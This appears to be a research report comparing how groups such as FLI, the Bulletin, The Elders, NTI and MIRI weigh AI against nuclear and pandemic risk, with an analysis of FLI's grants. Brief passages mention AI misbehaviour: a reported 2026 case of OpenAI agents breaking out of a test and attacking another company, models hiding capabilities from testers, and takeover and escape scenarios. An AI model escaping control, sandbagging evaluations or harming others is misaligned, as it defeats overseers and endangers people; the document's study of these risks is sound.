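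The psychologist Steven Pinker called the Clock a propaganda stunt in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He pointed out that it was further from midnight in 1962, the year of the Cuban Missile Crisis, than in the much calmer year of 2007, partly because the Bulletin had by then added climate change to its idea of doomsday. The Bulletin usually answers that the missile crisis ended before anyone could move the hands, and that the Clock follows longer trends. That answer doesn't address the objection about climate change. A war can kill millions of people in an afternoon, while warming takes decades, and readers can't tell which danger moved the hands unless they read the text that the board publishes with the time.

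On nuclear weapons, the board pointed to three conflicts in 2025 that could have escalated: Russia's war in Ukraine, 88 hours of fighting between India and Pakistan, and Israeli and American air strikes on Iran. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sliding further down a slippery nuclear slope* (2026) reports that Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for several weapons, and that the strikes left the uranium's location unclear. The board also described China's growing arsenal, American plans for a missile shield, and the approaching end of New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range weapons. It asked the two countries to keep to the treaty's central limits, exchange data and start new talks. The treaty expired in February 2026. On climate, the board noted that carbon dioxide had reached 150% of its preindustrial level and criticized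 the Trump administration's opposition to renewable energy.

Only one of the board's four biological worries depends on AI, namely tools that could help people design new pathogens or obtain known ones. The others are mirror life, state weapons programs, and cuts to American public health agencies. The Bulletin has also worked on laboratory safety. A task force it convened published recommendations in 2024 for overseeing research on pathogens that could cause pandemics.

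The board treats AI almost entirely as something that makes other dangers worse. It worries about deepfakes and disinformation, language models that invent facts, and armed forces that rely on systems nobody can inspect. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026) noted that the head of US Strategic Command has promised that a human will always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but has also said that AI may become part of the software that informs that decision. The board thinks heavy reliance on such software could be dangerous even if a human makes the final decision. It asked for talks on military guidelines, not a pause, and did not mention superintelligence or AI that escapes human control.

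The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' board was much firmer about mirror life. *The biosecurity outlook* (2026) reports that in December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries concluded that mirror bacteria might spread through most ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants on a huge scale. They urged researchers not to create such organisms without compelling evidence that the result would not be catastrophic. Their request is structured like the Statement on Superintelligence, but without the demand for public consent. The board wants treaties and national laws to prevent mirror life, so it accepts that governments should block a technology before anyone has built it. Mirror life is an easier case than AI, though, because no company earns money from it, no army wants it, and its most prominent critics include scientists who had hoped to make it.

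Some people close to the Bulletin worry more about AI itself than the 2026 statement suggests. FLI co-founder Jaan Tallinn sits on the Bulletin's Board of Sponsors. In November 2025 he appeared with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president, at a fundraising evening on AI as an existential risk, according to the Bulletin's *2025 Annual Report*. Inviting both men suits a magazine that publishes disagreement more than it would suit a campaign.

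### The Elders and the letter on long-view leadership

The Elders run separate programs on AI and nuclear weapons and also campaign on pandemics. Their joint letter with FLI in February 2024 covered all three, plus climate change. In the Future of Life Institute's *Open letter calling on world leaders to show long-view leadership*, the signatories asked governments to:

- relaunch arms control talks to reduce the risk of nuclear war
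- conclude an equitable pandemic treaty
- begin to build global governance that makes AI "a force for good, not a runaway risk"
- agree on how to pay for a transition to clean energy.

More than 130 politicians, celebrities, entrepreneurs and investors signed the Elders' letter at its launch, including the former British prime minister Gordon Brown (Duncan, 2024, *Former world leaders call for 'long-view leadership' on threats to humanity*). FLI now counts 2,672 signatures, against 31,810 for its pause letter. The Elders' letter does not ask for a pause, which FLI had requested less than a year earlier. The two groups agreed that AI needed governing, and each continued to make its own demands elsewhere.

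Governments have since more or less met one of the requests. Members of the World Health Organization adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but postponed a disputed annex on how countries share pathogen samples and the vaccines developed from them. Negotiations began long before the letter, so The Elders can claim little of the credit. Arms control has weakened. Two days before New START ended, The Elders were still appealing to Presidents Putin and Trump to secure a new deal. The AI request is too general to tell whether governments have met it.

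The Elders have become more specific about AI since then, without moving towards a halt. In 2023 they warned that the permissive rules under which the internet developed would not be enough, and said they did not believe the industry could regulate itself. In *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), they joined a group of AI leaders and Nobel laureates in telling governments that the gap between AI's capabilities and its governance was becoming a crisis. The Elders now want a global body to set norms, legal limits on military AI, and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They list AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons among the existential threats, but describe the underlying problem as a failure of political leadership. If they are right, the remedy is for governments to take charge of AI, and governments would then decide whether to slow it down.

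The Elders' chair, the former Colombian president Juan Manuel Santos, spoke at the assembly in July 2026. In *AI must be developed and governed in the interests of humanity*, he said that no existing nuclear agreement takes account of AI, and that hundreds of thousands of people once marched against nuclear weapons but the issue now barely registers with the public. According to The Elders, he and another Elder, the Congolese surgeon Denis Mukwege, signed the assembly's declaration. Mary Robinson signed the Statement on Superintelligence, so at least three Elders have now backed texts that go further than the group does.

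### The Rome assembly

The first Nobel Laureate Assembly for the Prevention of Nuclear War met in Chicago in July 2025, with about 20 laureates and 60 nuclear experts. *The Nobel Laureate Assembly Declaration for the Prevention of Nuclear War* (2025) describes nuclear war as the only challenge that "could end civilization in an afternoon". It also mentions AI, but calls only for more dialogue between states about AI's scientific, legal and military implications.

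A year later, a meeting gave AI and nuclear weapons equal attention. More than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists, clergy and staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, met from 14 to 16 July 2026 at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome. Pope Leo XIV had published an encyclical on AI that May. ZENIT's *Here Is What the Vatican Summit of Nobel Laureates, World Leaders* (2026) lists the organizers, including International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), the Bulletin, the University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory and Pugwash, a network of scientists that has worked on disarmament since 1957. The organizers wanted to draw public attention to the combined danger of AI and nuclear weapons, according to Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026).

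The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly adopted *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), known as the Rome Declaration. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that over a dozen laureates signed it at Rome's city hall on the assembly's last day. The declaration says humanity must "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear", but "disarm" means quite different things in the two cases.

They want negotiations that lead to the verifiable and irreversible elimination of nuclear weapons within an agreed time limit. Until then, they want states to stop enlarging their arsenals, lower alert levels, give leaders more time to decide, and give up plans to launch on warning (before an incoming missile has landed).

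For AI, the participants want governments and companies to "enable coordinated slowdown of frontier AI development" by setting up verification and strong evaluations. They did not name a level of capability, a length of time or an exit condition for the slowdown, and a government could set up these measures without ever using them. But FLI's 2023 letter demanded a halt before anyone could verify one, and no laboratory complied.

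They also wanted no one to begin fully automated recursive self-improvement without the means to monitor and stop it. Aguirre, at FLI, wants it halted altogether. The Rome wording would allow a company to go ahead if it had a working off-switch, or if it kept a few researchers in the loop and said the process wasn't fully automated. The wording doesn't specify who would judge whether the off-switch works.

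The assembly asked for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command and launch systems. It also wanted nuclear states to review how an attacker might use AI to tamper with their forces. The treaty would be more useful than the promise that a human will always decide, because it could cover the software that influences the decision. But "reckless" is a poor word for a treaty, since every government will consider its own systems careful.

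Participants emphasized different messages. Peace and Health Blog's *Global Nobel Laureates call for the abolition of nuclear weapons* (2026), published by IPPNW, led with abolition and presented AI as a further reason for it. The Arms Control Association's magazine put slowing AI first in its headline. Such differences are normal in a coalition and may explain why the text is so broad. It covers job losses, liability, media literacy and a digital commons, but not pandemics or biological weapons, even though the Bulletin's board had included mirror life in its own statement that January.

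The assembly has had little time to influence anyone. In *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026), Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the declaration a useful starting point whose practical value would depend on governments turning it into rules. On 29 July more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their request was close to what the laureates wanted, but they gave a different reason, saying they might soon automate AI research. Clarke did not suggest that the assembly prompted them.

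### Have the nuclear and biosecurity specialists endorsed a pause?

Neither the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) nor the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) is known to have endorsed an AI pause, and their recent work takes a different approach. NTI calls for coordinated leadership, guardrails and new policies to keep AI from upsetting relations between nuclear powers or helping cause a biological catastrophe. Both dangers come from how people use AI, and NTI does not campaign on the risk of an AI system acting against everyone.

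NTI's most practical recent step is a working group with Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety. SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, gives technical advice. The group includes experts from China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States who test whether AI models can help with dangerous biology. If testers in each country use different questions and pass marks, one government may clear a model that another considers hazardous, and neither can check the other's reasoning. Common methods would reduce that problem and help anyone who later wanted to make a pause depend on test results, though NTI has not proposed this.

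NTI also commissioned a YouGov poll with ReThink Media, a group that helps advocacy organizations with communications. The poll found that 85% of registered voters want the United States to work with China to reduce AI risks. The result is encouraging for advocates of cooperation, but it can't show what kind of cooperation voters want. A voter who would support a ban on large training runs and a voter who would accept a hotline between Washington and Beijing would both say yes.

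The Federation of American Scientists has a Global Risk team that covers nuclear war, pandemics, biological attack and collision with a large near-Earth object. Much of its nuclear work does not involve AI. Its analysts study photographs and satellite images for signs of activity that governments do not announce, such as continued construction of a security perimeter at RAF Lakenheath, a British airbase where the United States may have stationed nuclear weapons. In 2025 the federation organized a bootcamp, funded by the Carnegie Corporation of New York, to teach these methods to younger analysts. It favours delaying or restricting particular uses of AI, as it recommended in *Converging Risks*.

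NTI and the FAS probably also have practical reasons not to campaign to stop the companies whose models they want to examine. NTI needs Chinese and American testers to share their methods, and the FAS advises officials in a government that opposes slowing AI. Such a campaign would make this work harder.

### Two small institutes with wide agendas

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which Seth Baum and Tony Barrett founded in 2011, studies several catastrophic risks and how to compare them. *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018), by Baum, Robert de Neufville and Barrett, sets out 14 ways a nuclear war could begin and lists 60 historical incidents that might have led to one. They did not calculate an overall probability, because the incidents show how often the world came near war but not how close each one came to causing it.

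Baum later applied a similar method to AI. In *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models* (2024), he listed the abilities an AI system might need to take over the world and compared them with those of the models of the time. The models fell well short, so he thought aggressive governance was unwarranted unless warning signs appeared. This is Baum's view, not a campaign position of the institute, and it is already dated. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and attacked another company, which looks like one of the warning signs he had in mind. Still, he gave one of the clearest accounts in this comparison of what evidence should change his mind.

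The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that Otto Barten founded in 2021, comes closest to combining a proposal for an AI halt with a concern for other risks. In *Time* in November 2024, Barten argued for a treaty under which countries would stop dangerous training once their AI safety institutes judged that a loss of control was close. Laboratories could work normally until then, so the treaty would disrupt their work little if the danger turned out to be remote. But it relies on testers to recognize the danger in time, and a model that can detect testing may hide its capabilities.

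The observatory also describes nuclear war and man-made pandemics as existential risks, but its known projects concern AI, so it would not count as doing standing work on the other two. In 2023, for example, Alexia Georgiadis, working with the observatory, asked American and Dutch participants to name likely causes of human extinction before and after they read or watched a news item about AI. More of them named AI afterwards, which is unsurprising so soon after the item.

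### What the single-cause AI campaigners say about the other risks

PauseAI began in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants an international treaty to pause the most powerful AI. One of its reasons is the risk of biological weapons, because a model might explain to an amateur how to make a pathogen. A pause would keep future models from giving better help, but existing models would remain available. Checking DNA orders, the sort of measure NTI works on, would do more to reduce the risk from those models. PauseAI itself focuses its campaigning on AI companies. In August 2025, 60 British politicians signed a letter it organized, which accused Google of breaking a promise on AI safety.

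Campaigners often begin from a sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023, whose signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Elders included the full comparison when they first warned about AI. ControlAI cites the same sentence in the statement it takes to British parliamentarians but leaves out pandemics and nuclear war, which would be a distraction in a short text meant to win support for AI legislation. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had supported the campaign.

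PauseAI and ControlAI both want an international body with powers like those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries with civilian reactors do not divert material to weapons. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) also drew on arms control for their draft agreement. The comparison with nuclear material is apt in that AI chips, like enriched uranium, are scarce, and inspectors can count them. But the IAEA model fits badly in another respect, because the agency mostly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep theirs. An AI treaty would achieve very little unless it bound the two leaders in AI, the United States and China.

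The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer match, because it bans a whole class of weapons for everyone. It also shows how such a ban can fail, since governments gave it no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret weapons program for years after signing it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, has explicitly ranked AI above nuclear war as a risk. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an essay for *Time*, he wrote that diplomats should treat preventing extinction by AI as "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", reasoning that some people would survive a nuclear war but nobody would survive superintelligence. He argued that countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke a ban, even at some risk of nuclear war. He did not propose using nuclear weapons, although some readers thought he had.

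The argument depends on how likely each outcome is. Yudkowsky is nearly certain that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and on that assumption a modest risk of nuclear war is the lesser evil. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and thinks air strikes on a nuclear power would probably escalate should reach the opposite conclusion. FLI could hardly adopt his view without abandoning its nuclear work.

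Yudkowsky also considered exempting AI trained only to solve biology problems, provided that it never learned from internet text or began to talk and plan, but said he would drop the exemption if it complicated a ban. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, tell a story in which an escaped AI spreads an engineered virus. The virus is only an example, and they expect that a superintelligence would find another method if people blocked that one. The FAS assumes that an attacker needs materials, skill and time, so every added obstacle lowers the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares think no set of obstacles would stop a superintelligence, so MIRI works on preventing one from being built and not on vaccines or DNA screening.

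## How is the money divided among AI, nuclear and biological risk?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent $46.2 million in 2025 but does not publish how much went to each risk. Judging by its published grants, about 7–10% of the $43.2 million it gave away from 2023 to 2025 went to research on nuclear war and at least 3% to work on AI together with other dangers. None of the grants it lists for those years is for biological risk alone. Most of the remainder probably went to AI, although outsiders can't trace all of it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) is harder to assess because it is part of the University of Cambridge and has no accounts of its own.

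### What FLI's accounts cover

Charities report their spending by type of expense, which shows little about how they divide money, staff and attention among risks. The main headings in FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, which are in the German parliament's register of lobbyists, are grants ($26.7 million), marketing and communications ($5.8 million), payroll ($5.0 million), and legal and professional fees ($4.4 million). The pay of an employee who works on both the EU's AI Act and nuclear command is included in the single payroll figure.

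| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | $379.0M | $16.3M | $17.4M | $46.2M |
| Grants to other charities | $372.7M | $9.2M | $7.3M | $26.7M |
| Donations received | $0.02M | $4.9M | $21.1M | $45.2M |
| Net assets at year end | $11.6M | $1.2M | $5.1M | $4.3M |

The 2022 column comes from FLI's *Statements of Financial Position*, which lists 2023 grants of $9.9 million. FLI later moved about $0.7 million of that to a separate line for contracts and awards, and the table uses the revised 2023 figure from FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* for 2024.

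Marketing has been FLI's fastest-growing expense, rising from $1.0 million in 2023 to $1.9 million in 2024 and $5.8 million in 2025, while payroll roughly doubled. FLI's main public campaign of 2025 was the Statement on Superintelligence, so most of this money probably went to AI. Marketing spending will rise again if FLI spends its whole budget for the 2026 Protect What's Human advertisements.

Job titles don't show much about how the money is divided either. FLI's 2024 tax return, reproduced in ProPublica's database of American charities, lists six senior employees besides the board. They run the institute as a whole, its Futures program, operations, communications, American policy and policy in general. None of their titles is tied to AI, nuclear or biological risk.

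A note in the 2025 accounts suggests that FLI's grants all go to AI, but it is probably old text that nobody updated. It describes the grants as going to research teams in a global program for keeping AI beneficial to humanity. That wording fits the AI safety program that Elon Musk paid for in 2015, and FLI has funded nuclear research since then.

### What happened to the $372.7 million?

FLI was a small charity until 2021. Its tax returns show $13.5 million in donations over its first seven years and no salaries before 2021. The EA Forum lists two institutional funders from the period up to 2022, Open Philanthropy ($1.9 million) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($500,000).

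In 2021 FLI reported $670.5 million of donations. Almost all of it must have come from Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, because FLI calls him its largest donor "by far" and had never before raised more than $3.3 million in a year. After losses on selling some of the assets, FLI had $537.1 million at the end of 2021. In 2022 it lost $150.8 million on its investments and recorded $372.7 million as grants to charitable organizations, and it ended the year with $11.6 million.

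Taken at face value, the figures show that FLI gave away about fourteen times as much in 2022 as in 2025. FLI did not name the recipients in its accounts, but the later figures suggest that most of the money stayed within a group of related organizations. In 2025 the Lightcone Foundation gave FLI $45.2 million, 99% of FLI's revenue, while all other donors together gave $36,821. FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, sits on Lightcone's board, and FLI reports the foundation as a related party.

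FLI also says on its *Finances* page that part of Buterin's gift serves as an endowment, which covered the gap between income and spending in 2025. FLI's net assets were only $4.3 million, too little to include an endowment of that size. Both can be true if Lightcone holds the endowment. In that case, FLI moved much of the gift to one or more related foundations in 2022, and at least one of them now funds FLI. This funding had probably begun by 2024, when more than 99% of FLI's donations arrived as investments rather than cash.

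If this is right, the $372.7 million mostly moved from one holder to another. It isn't evidence of how FLI ranks AI against nuclear war, so the estimate below leaves out 2022.

FLI has received more than 1,800 donations since 2014 and presents itself as having a broad base of support, but most of its money did not come from a broad base. It refuses money from governments, large technology companies and any company trying to build AI with general human abilities. It states that Buterin has no role in its decisions, while Jaan Tallinn, a past donor, votes as one of five directors. The directors themselves chose the tilt towards AI, since none of the money FLI held at the end of 2025 came with donor restrictions and they could legally have spent far more of it on nuclear weapons or pandemics.

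### Sorting the grants by risk

FLI publishes short descriptions of selected grants in *2023 Grants*, *2024 Grants* and *2025 Grants*, and describes its ten nuclear grants separately. The table sorts these 40 grants using four rules:

- A grant counts under the purpose FLI gives for it. If FLI gave general support, the grant counts under the recipient's main subject.
- A grant is "combined" if it concerns AI and another danger, or extreme risks in general.
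- A passing comparison doesn't count. FLI mentions pandemics and nuclear war when it describes the Center for AI Safety, but the center works on AI.
- Doubtful cases go under "combined", so that the AI-only column is not too high.

| List | AI only | AI combined with other risks | Nuclear | Biological | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
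| 2025 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Nuclear War Research, awarded 2023 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 23 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 2 | 40 |

The three combined grants of 2023 went to XLab in Chicago, the Oxford China Policy Lab, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that advises governments on extreme risks. The Oxford grant is the most doubtful to count as combined, since the lab studies rivalry between the United States and China with a particular focus on AI. The two combined grants of 2024 went to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) for *Converging Risks* and to The Elders for their work on long-view leadership. Both "other" grants went to the Foresight Institute, which promotes hopeful visions of future technology.

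None of the 40 grants is mainly about biological risk. The Foresight Institute works on biotechnology, but it focuses on reversing ageing and improving cognition. FAS covered engineered pathogens, but only as one of several dangers that AI might worsen.

The AI grants also changed in kind. In 2023 FLI mostly supported research and policy groups, such as Redwood Research, which studies how to make AI systems follow human intentions, and the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested models for dangerous abilities. In 2025 half of the listed grants went to projects aimed at wider audiences: an initiative investigating the AI industry, a faith-based project in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" program, and digital content from HITRECORD, the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt's production company. FLI was about to bring similar people together behind its Pro-Human AI Declaration. Because the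 grants supported that campaign, money is less likely to return to nuclear or biological research while the campaign lasts.

The table has several gaps:

- FLI lists only "some" of its grants for each year and gives no amounts in these lists. A count treats a $145,000 grant and a $1.5 million grant as equal.
- The table omits three listed grants from 2021 and five from 2022. Even if all eight were for nuclear or biological work, AI-only grants would still be the largest group, at 23 of 48.
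- FLI's support for the Normandy P5 Initiative and for CSER's directorship is missing from the lists for 2023 to 2025. Both may be among the eight omitted grants.
- The table leaves out fellowships and most grants awarded through open calls, nearly all of which concern AI.

The last gap is probably the most important. In *Grantmaking work*, FLI lists 13 grants on preventing AI from concentrating power, and in July 2024 it announced 16 more on using AI to solve specific problems. Adding both sets would bring the AI-only grants to 52 of 69 and reduce the nuclear share from a quarter to about a seventh. FLI has also funded doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships on AI safety since 2021 and added doctoral fellowships on US-China relations over AI in 2024. It offers none on nuclear weapons or pandemics.

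### What the nuclear grants cost

FLI made ten grants for research on the consequences of nuclear war. The two largest, of $500,000 each, went to Alan Robock and to Christoph Müller of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, whose project is *Improving the representation of crop production losses due to nuclear conflict (CODEC)*. Christian Folberth, at an international research institute near Vienna, received $462,024 for *Advanced ensemble projections for indirect impacts of nuclear war*, also a crop study. Francesco Pausata of the University of Quebec in Montreal received $450,000 for *Constraining Nuclear War Fire Emissions and their Impacts on the Climate System*, and James Haywood of the University of Exeter received $272,000 for *StratospHeric aerosol Impacts under Various nuclEaR conflict scenarios (SHIVER)*.

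Susan Solomon of MIT received $283,857 for *Halogen-catalyzed reactions on smoke destroy the ozone layer after regional nuclear war*. Like Robock and Owen Toon, she had already won the Future of Life Award. The smallest of these grants, $144,992, went to Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons at the Stevens Institute of Technology, for *TARGETMAP*.

These seven grants add up to $2,612,873. The other three went to Toon, to Nicole Lovenduski of the University of Colorado Boulder for *The cascading impacts of postnuclear ultraviolet radiation on photosynthesizers* (2023), and to a team simulating urban fires. The whole program probably cost between $3.0 million and $4.1 million, based on the size of grant FLI expected to make and the minimum it had promised. Nearly all of that would have paid for research, because FLI limited universities' overheads to 15% of direct costs.

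FLI counts a grant as spent when it makes an unconditional promise to pay, and it published the ten nuclear research awards in May 2023. If it booked all ten that year, nuclear research accounted for between a third and 45% of its 2023 grant money. No listed grant from 2024 or 2025 is for nuclear work unrelated to AI. The closest is the $1.5 million for the Federation of American Scientists, about a fifth of FLI's grants in 2024.

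Nuclear war was briefly one of the largest items in FLI's giving, then disappeared from its published lists as the budget grew. FLI gave little publicity to the 2023 peak in its nuclear grants. In the introduction to its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), it summarized its grantmaking as support for AI safety research, including the fellowships named after Buterin, and gave the film *Artificial Escalation* as its example of work on nuclear risk.

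FLI now describes itself more narrowly too. When it invited the nuclear proposals in 2022, it listed six concerns, two of them about AI: advanced AI, militarized AI, nuclear war, "bio-risk", biodiversity, and new online platforms that encourage people to cooperate. Nuclear war is still on its list, but it now calls itself an AI think tank, and its spending fits that description better than the old one. Repeating the whole nuclear program would cost less than a tenth of what FLI spent in 2025, so lack of money can't explain why it hasn't.

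### Who pays for CSER?

CSER's money comes from grants, gifts and the university's budget. Tallinn gave it early funding, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation paid for a project on extreme technological risks. FLI later helped fund the directorship, and Open Philanthropy paid for research on measuring what AI agents can do. The new master's degree brings in fees, which don't depend on donors' views on existential risk.

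There is no known public breakdown of CSER's income by donor, so its dependence on its largest donor cannot be calculated. But CSER has several funders, so it would probably survive losing any one of these grants more easily than FLI would survive losing Lightcone.

The same few people also back several of these funders. For example, Tallinn provides most of the money that the Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes. In 2024 FLI joined one of the fund's rounds, on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", a way of building verification into AI chips. This could help enforce a pause but would not address nuclear or biological risk.

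### The nuclear field after MacArthur

FLI's few million dollars mattered more to nuclear research than to FLI, because private money for nuclear work had become scarce. The MacArthur Foundation, for years one of the largest private funders of nuclear security, announced in 2021 that it would leave the field after a last round of grants. FLI opened its call for proposals the following year, while MacArthur was winding down its nuclear grants.

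The foundation Carnegie Corporation of New York calls itself the largest remaining private funder of nuclear security. In *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026), it reported giving about $180 million since 1983, or roughly $4 million a year, not adjusted for inflation. FLI's ten grants together were worth about as much as Carnegie gave in an average year. In 2025, though, FLI spent more on marketing than the $5.2 million that Carnegie awarded in January 2026 to the 12 recipients it chose on its own.

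Carnegie and its partners funded 20 organizations in that round, with grants of $300,000 to $800,000. Princeton received the most, for technical research on arms control. Others will keep talks between American and Russian experts going, train journalists, and study whether inspectors could detect a nuclear warhead in orbit. Under the rules used to classify FLI's grants, only one of the 20 grants combines AI with nuclear risk. It gives the Institute for Security and Technology $400,000 to teach nuclear specialists about AI and AI specialists about nuclear policy. Another grantee will use AI agents, but only as a tool for simulating how a crisis escalates. The other 18 grants concern nuclear weapons without AI, and FLI has listed no grants of that kind since 2023.

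Carnegie's *$3.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2025) describes seven grants on how technologies such as AI, spacecraft and quantum devices affect nuclear risk. One pays the Arms Control Association and two partners $500,000 for safety recommendations on AI in nuclear operations. One of those partners, the Center for AI Risk Management and Alignment, also received general support from FLI in 2025. Carnegie and FLI both support FAS. Carnegie is paying it and a British partner $500,000 to study whether new technologies could endanger mobile missile launchers on land and at sea.

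Eight of the 20 grants announced in January 2026 came from a consortium led by Carnegie Corporation of New York. The other members are Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and the Global Challenges Foundation. The consortium began in 2025 with commitments of about $10 million. Members often share the cost of a project, so adding up their separate announcements can count the same money twice or miss some of it. For example, Carnegie lists a total award of $487,000 for the Council on Strategic Risks' talks on keeping nuclear weapons out of space, with Longview among the supporters, but Carnegie's January announcement lists $350,000 for what appears to be the same project.

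Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs who promise part of their wealth to charity, funds work on several risks without running campaigns itself. It has a fund for global catastrophic risks, and it joined the nuclear consortium as one of several donors. Joining the consortium lets it support nuclear work without hiring nuclear staff.

#### The Rutgers grants

The largest private support for research on nuclear winter came from Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. In 2017 it recommended $2,982,206 over three years for Robock and Toon to model nuclear wars and their effects, from the fires to the world economy. In *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)*, it announced another $3 million over three years. The two grants to Robock and Toon total almost $6 million, well above the likely cost of all ten FLI grants.

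The second grant was due to end in 2023, the year FLI's money arrived. FLI gave Robock much less than Open Philanthropy had, but it gave the rest to other teams, whose results can test his. Work on nuclear winter is also harder to attribute to FLI alone because Open Philanthropy had funded the main team for years before FLI gave it a prize or a grant.

Open Philanthropy has separate focus areas for AI and biosecurity, but it filed the 2020 nuclear grant under the general heading of global catastrophic risks. Rutgers also received $400,000 under biosecurity, for international discussions on governing the life sciences, and $26,675 for a paper on how quickly AI might advance. Open Philanthropy therefore spent about fifteen times as much on nuclear winter at Rutgers as on biosecurity, and very little on AI. Rutgers is not typical of the funder's giving, because it employs Robock, but a funder's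 general priorities can still be a poor guide to an individual grant.

Other funders have since begun supporting the research. The University of Wisconsin–Madison reports more than $550,000 in funding for Sébastien Philippe, a nuclear engineer there, to model the effects of nuclear war from the first blast to food supplies and the world economy. The Ploughshares Fund, a foundation that works on nuclear weapons, is contributing $60,000, and the Carnegie-led consortium has awarded the university $300,000 for a model of this kind. The UN General Assembly has set up a scientific panel on the effects of nuclear war, which started work in September 2025. Scientists who relied on FLI's program can look elsewhere for support, though most of the new grants are no larger than FLI's were.

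## Why would one organization work on all three risks, and what speaks against it?

One argument for working on AI, nuclear war and pandemics together is that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, while the other two dangers already exist. Critics can answer that AI may be by far the largest of the three risks, so money and staff time would do more good there. Even people who agree about the risks can disagree about whether one organization should work on all three, because separate organizations could employ the experts on each.

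### The argument for combining them

The argument has five premises:

1. Advanced AI may arrive later than campaigners expect, because governments delay it or because the forecasts are wrong.
2. Nuclear war and pandemics remain possible in the meantime.
3. Expertise takes years to build, so an organization that drops a subject cannot quickly return to it.
4. The risks affect one another, and people who know only one of them will miss some of the danger.
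5. A broad organization has more credibility and more potential allies.

The claims about timing and continuing danger show only that somebody should work on each risk, so the case for one organization working on all three depends on the claims about expertise, interaction and allies.

Forecasts of AI have been wrong, but mostly by underestimating its progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The answers to 38 of the 172 questions are now known, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. On average, superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to the results that AI systems later achieved on four tests, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology. For example,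 superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

An organization that campaigns to delay superintelligence has more reason than most to think about what else could go wrong during the delay. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has asked for a moratorium of at least 15 years. If its campaign succeeded, the world would still face the risks from nuclear weapons and pathogens during that time. How much this matters depends on how large those risks are.

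### How large is each risk?

The best-known estimates of these risks come from *The Precipice* (2020) by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the following hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, and 1 in 6 from all causes. According to Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020), he wanted most effort to go into dangers that people create, and estimated that the world spent more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

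Participants in the 2022 tournament gave much lower figures. The table shows each group's median (middle) estimate. The AI figures come from Rose Hadshar, the nuclear ones from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, and the pathogen ones from Bridget Williams.

| Source | What the figure measures | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
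| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% | 3.3% (engineered only) | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters | Fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 0.38% | 0.012% | 0.074% |
| Specialists in each subject | Fewer than 5,000 people alive, by 2100 | 3% | 1.01% | 0.55% |

Ord's figures cover any event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, which could include a permanent worldwide dictatorship, while the tournament's figures cover only extinction or something very close to it. His also cover twenty more years. Both differences should make his estimates higher, but they can't plausibly explain why his estimate for pathogens is more than 250 times the tournament's.

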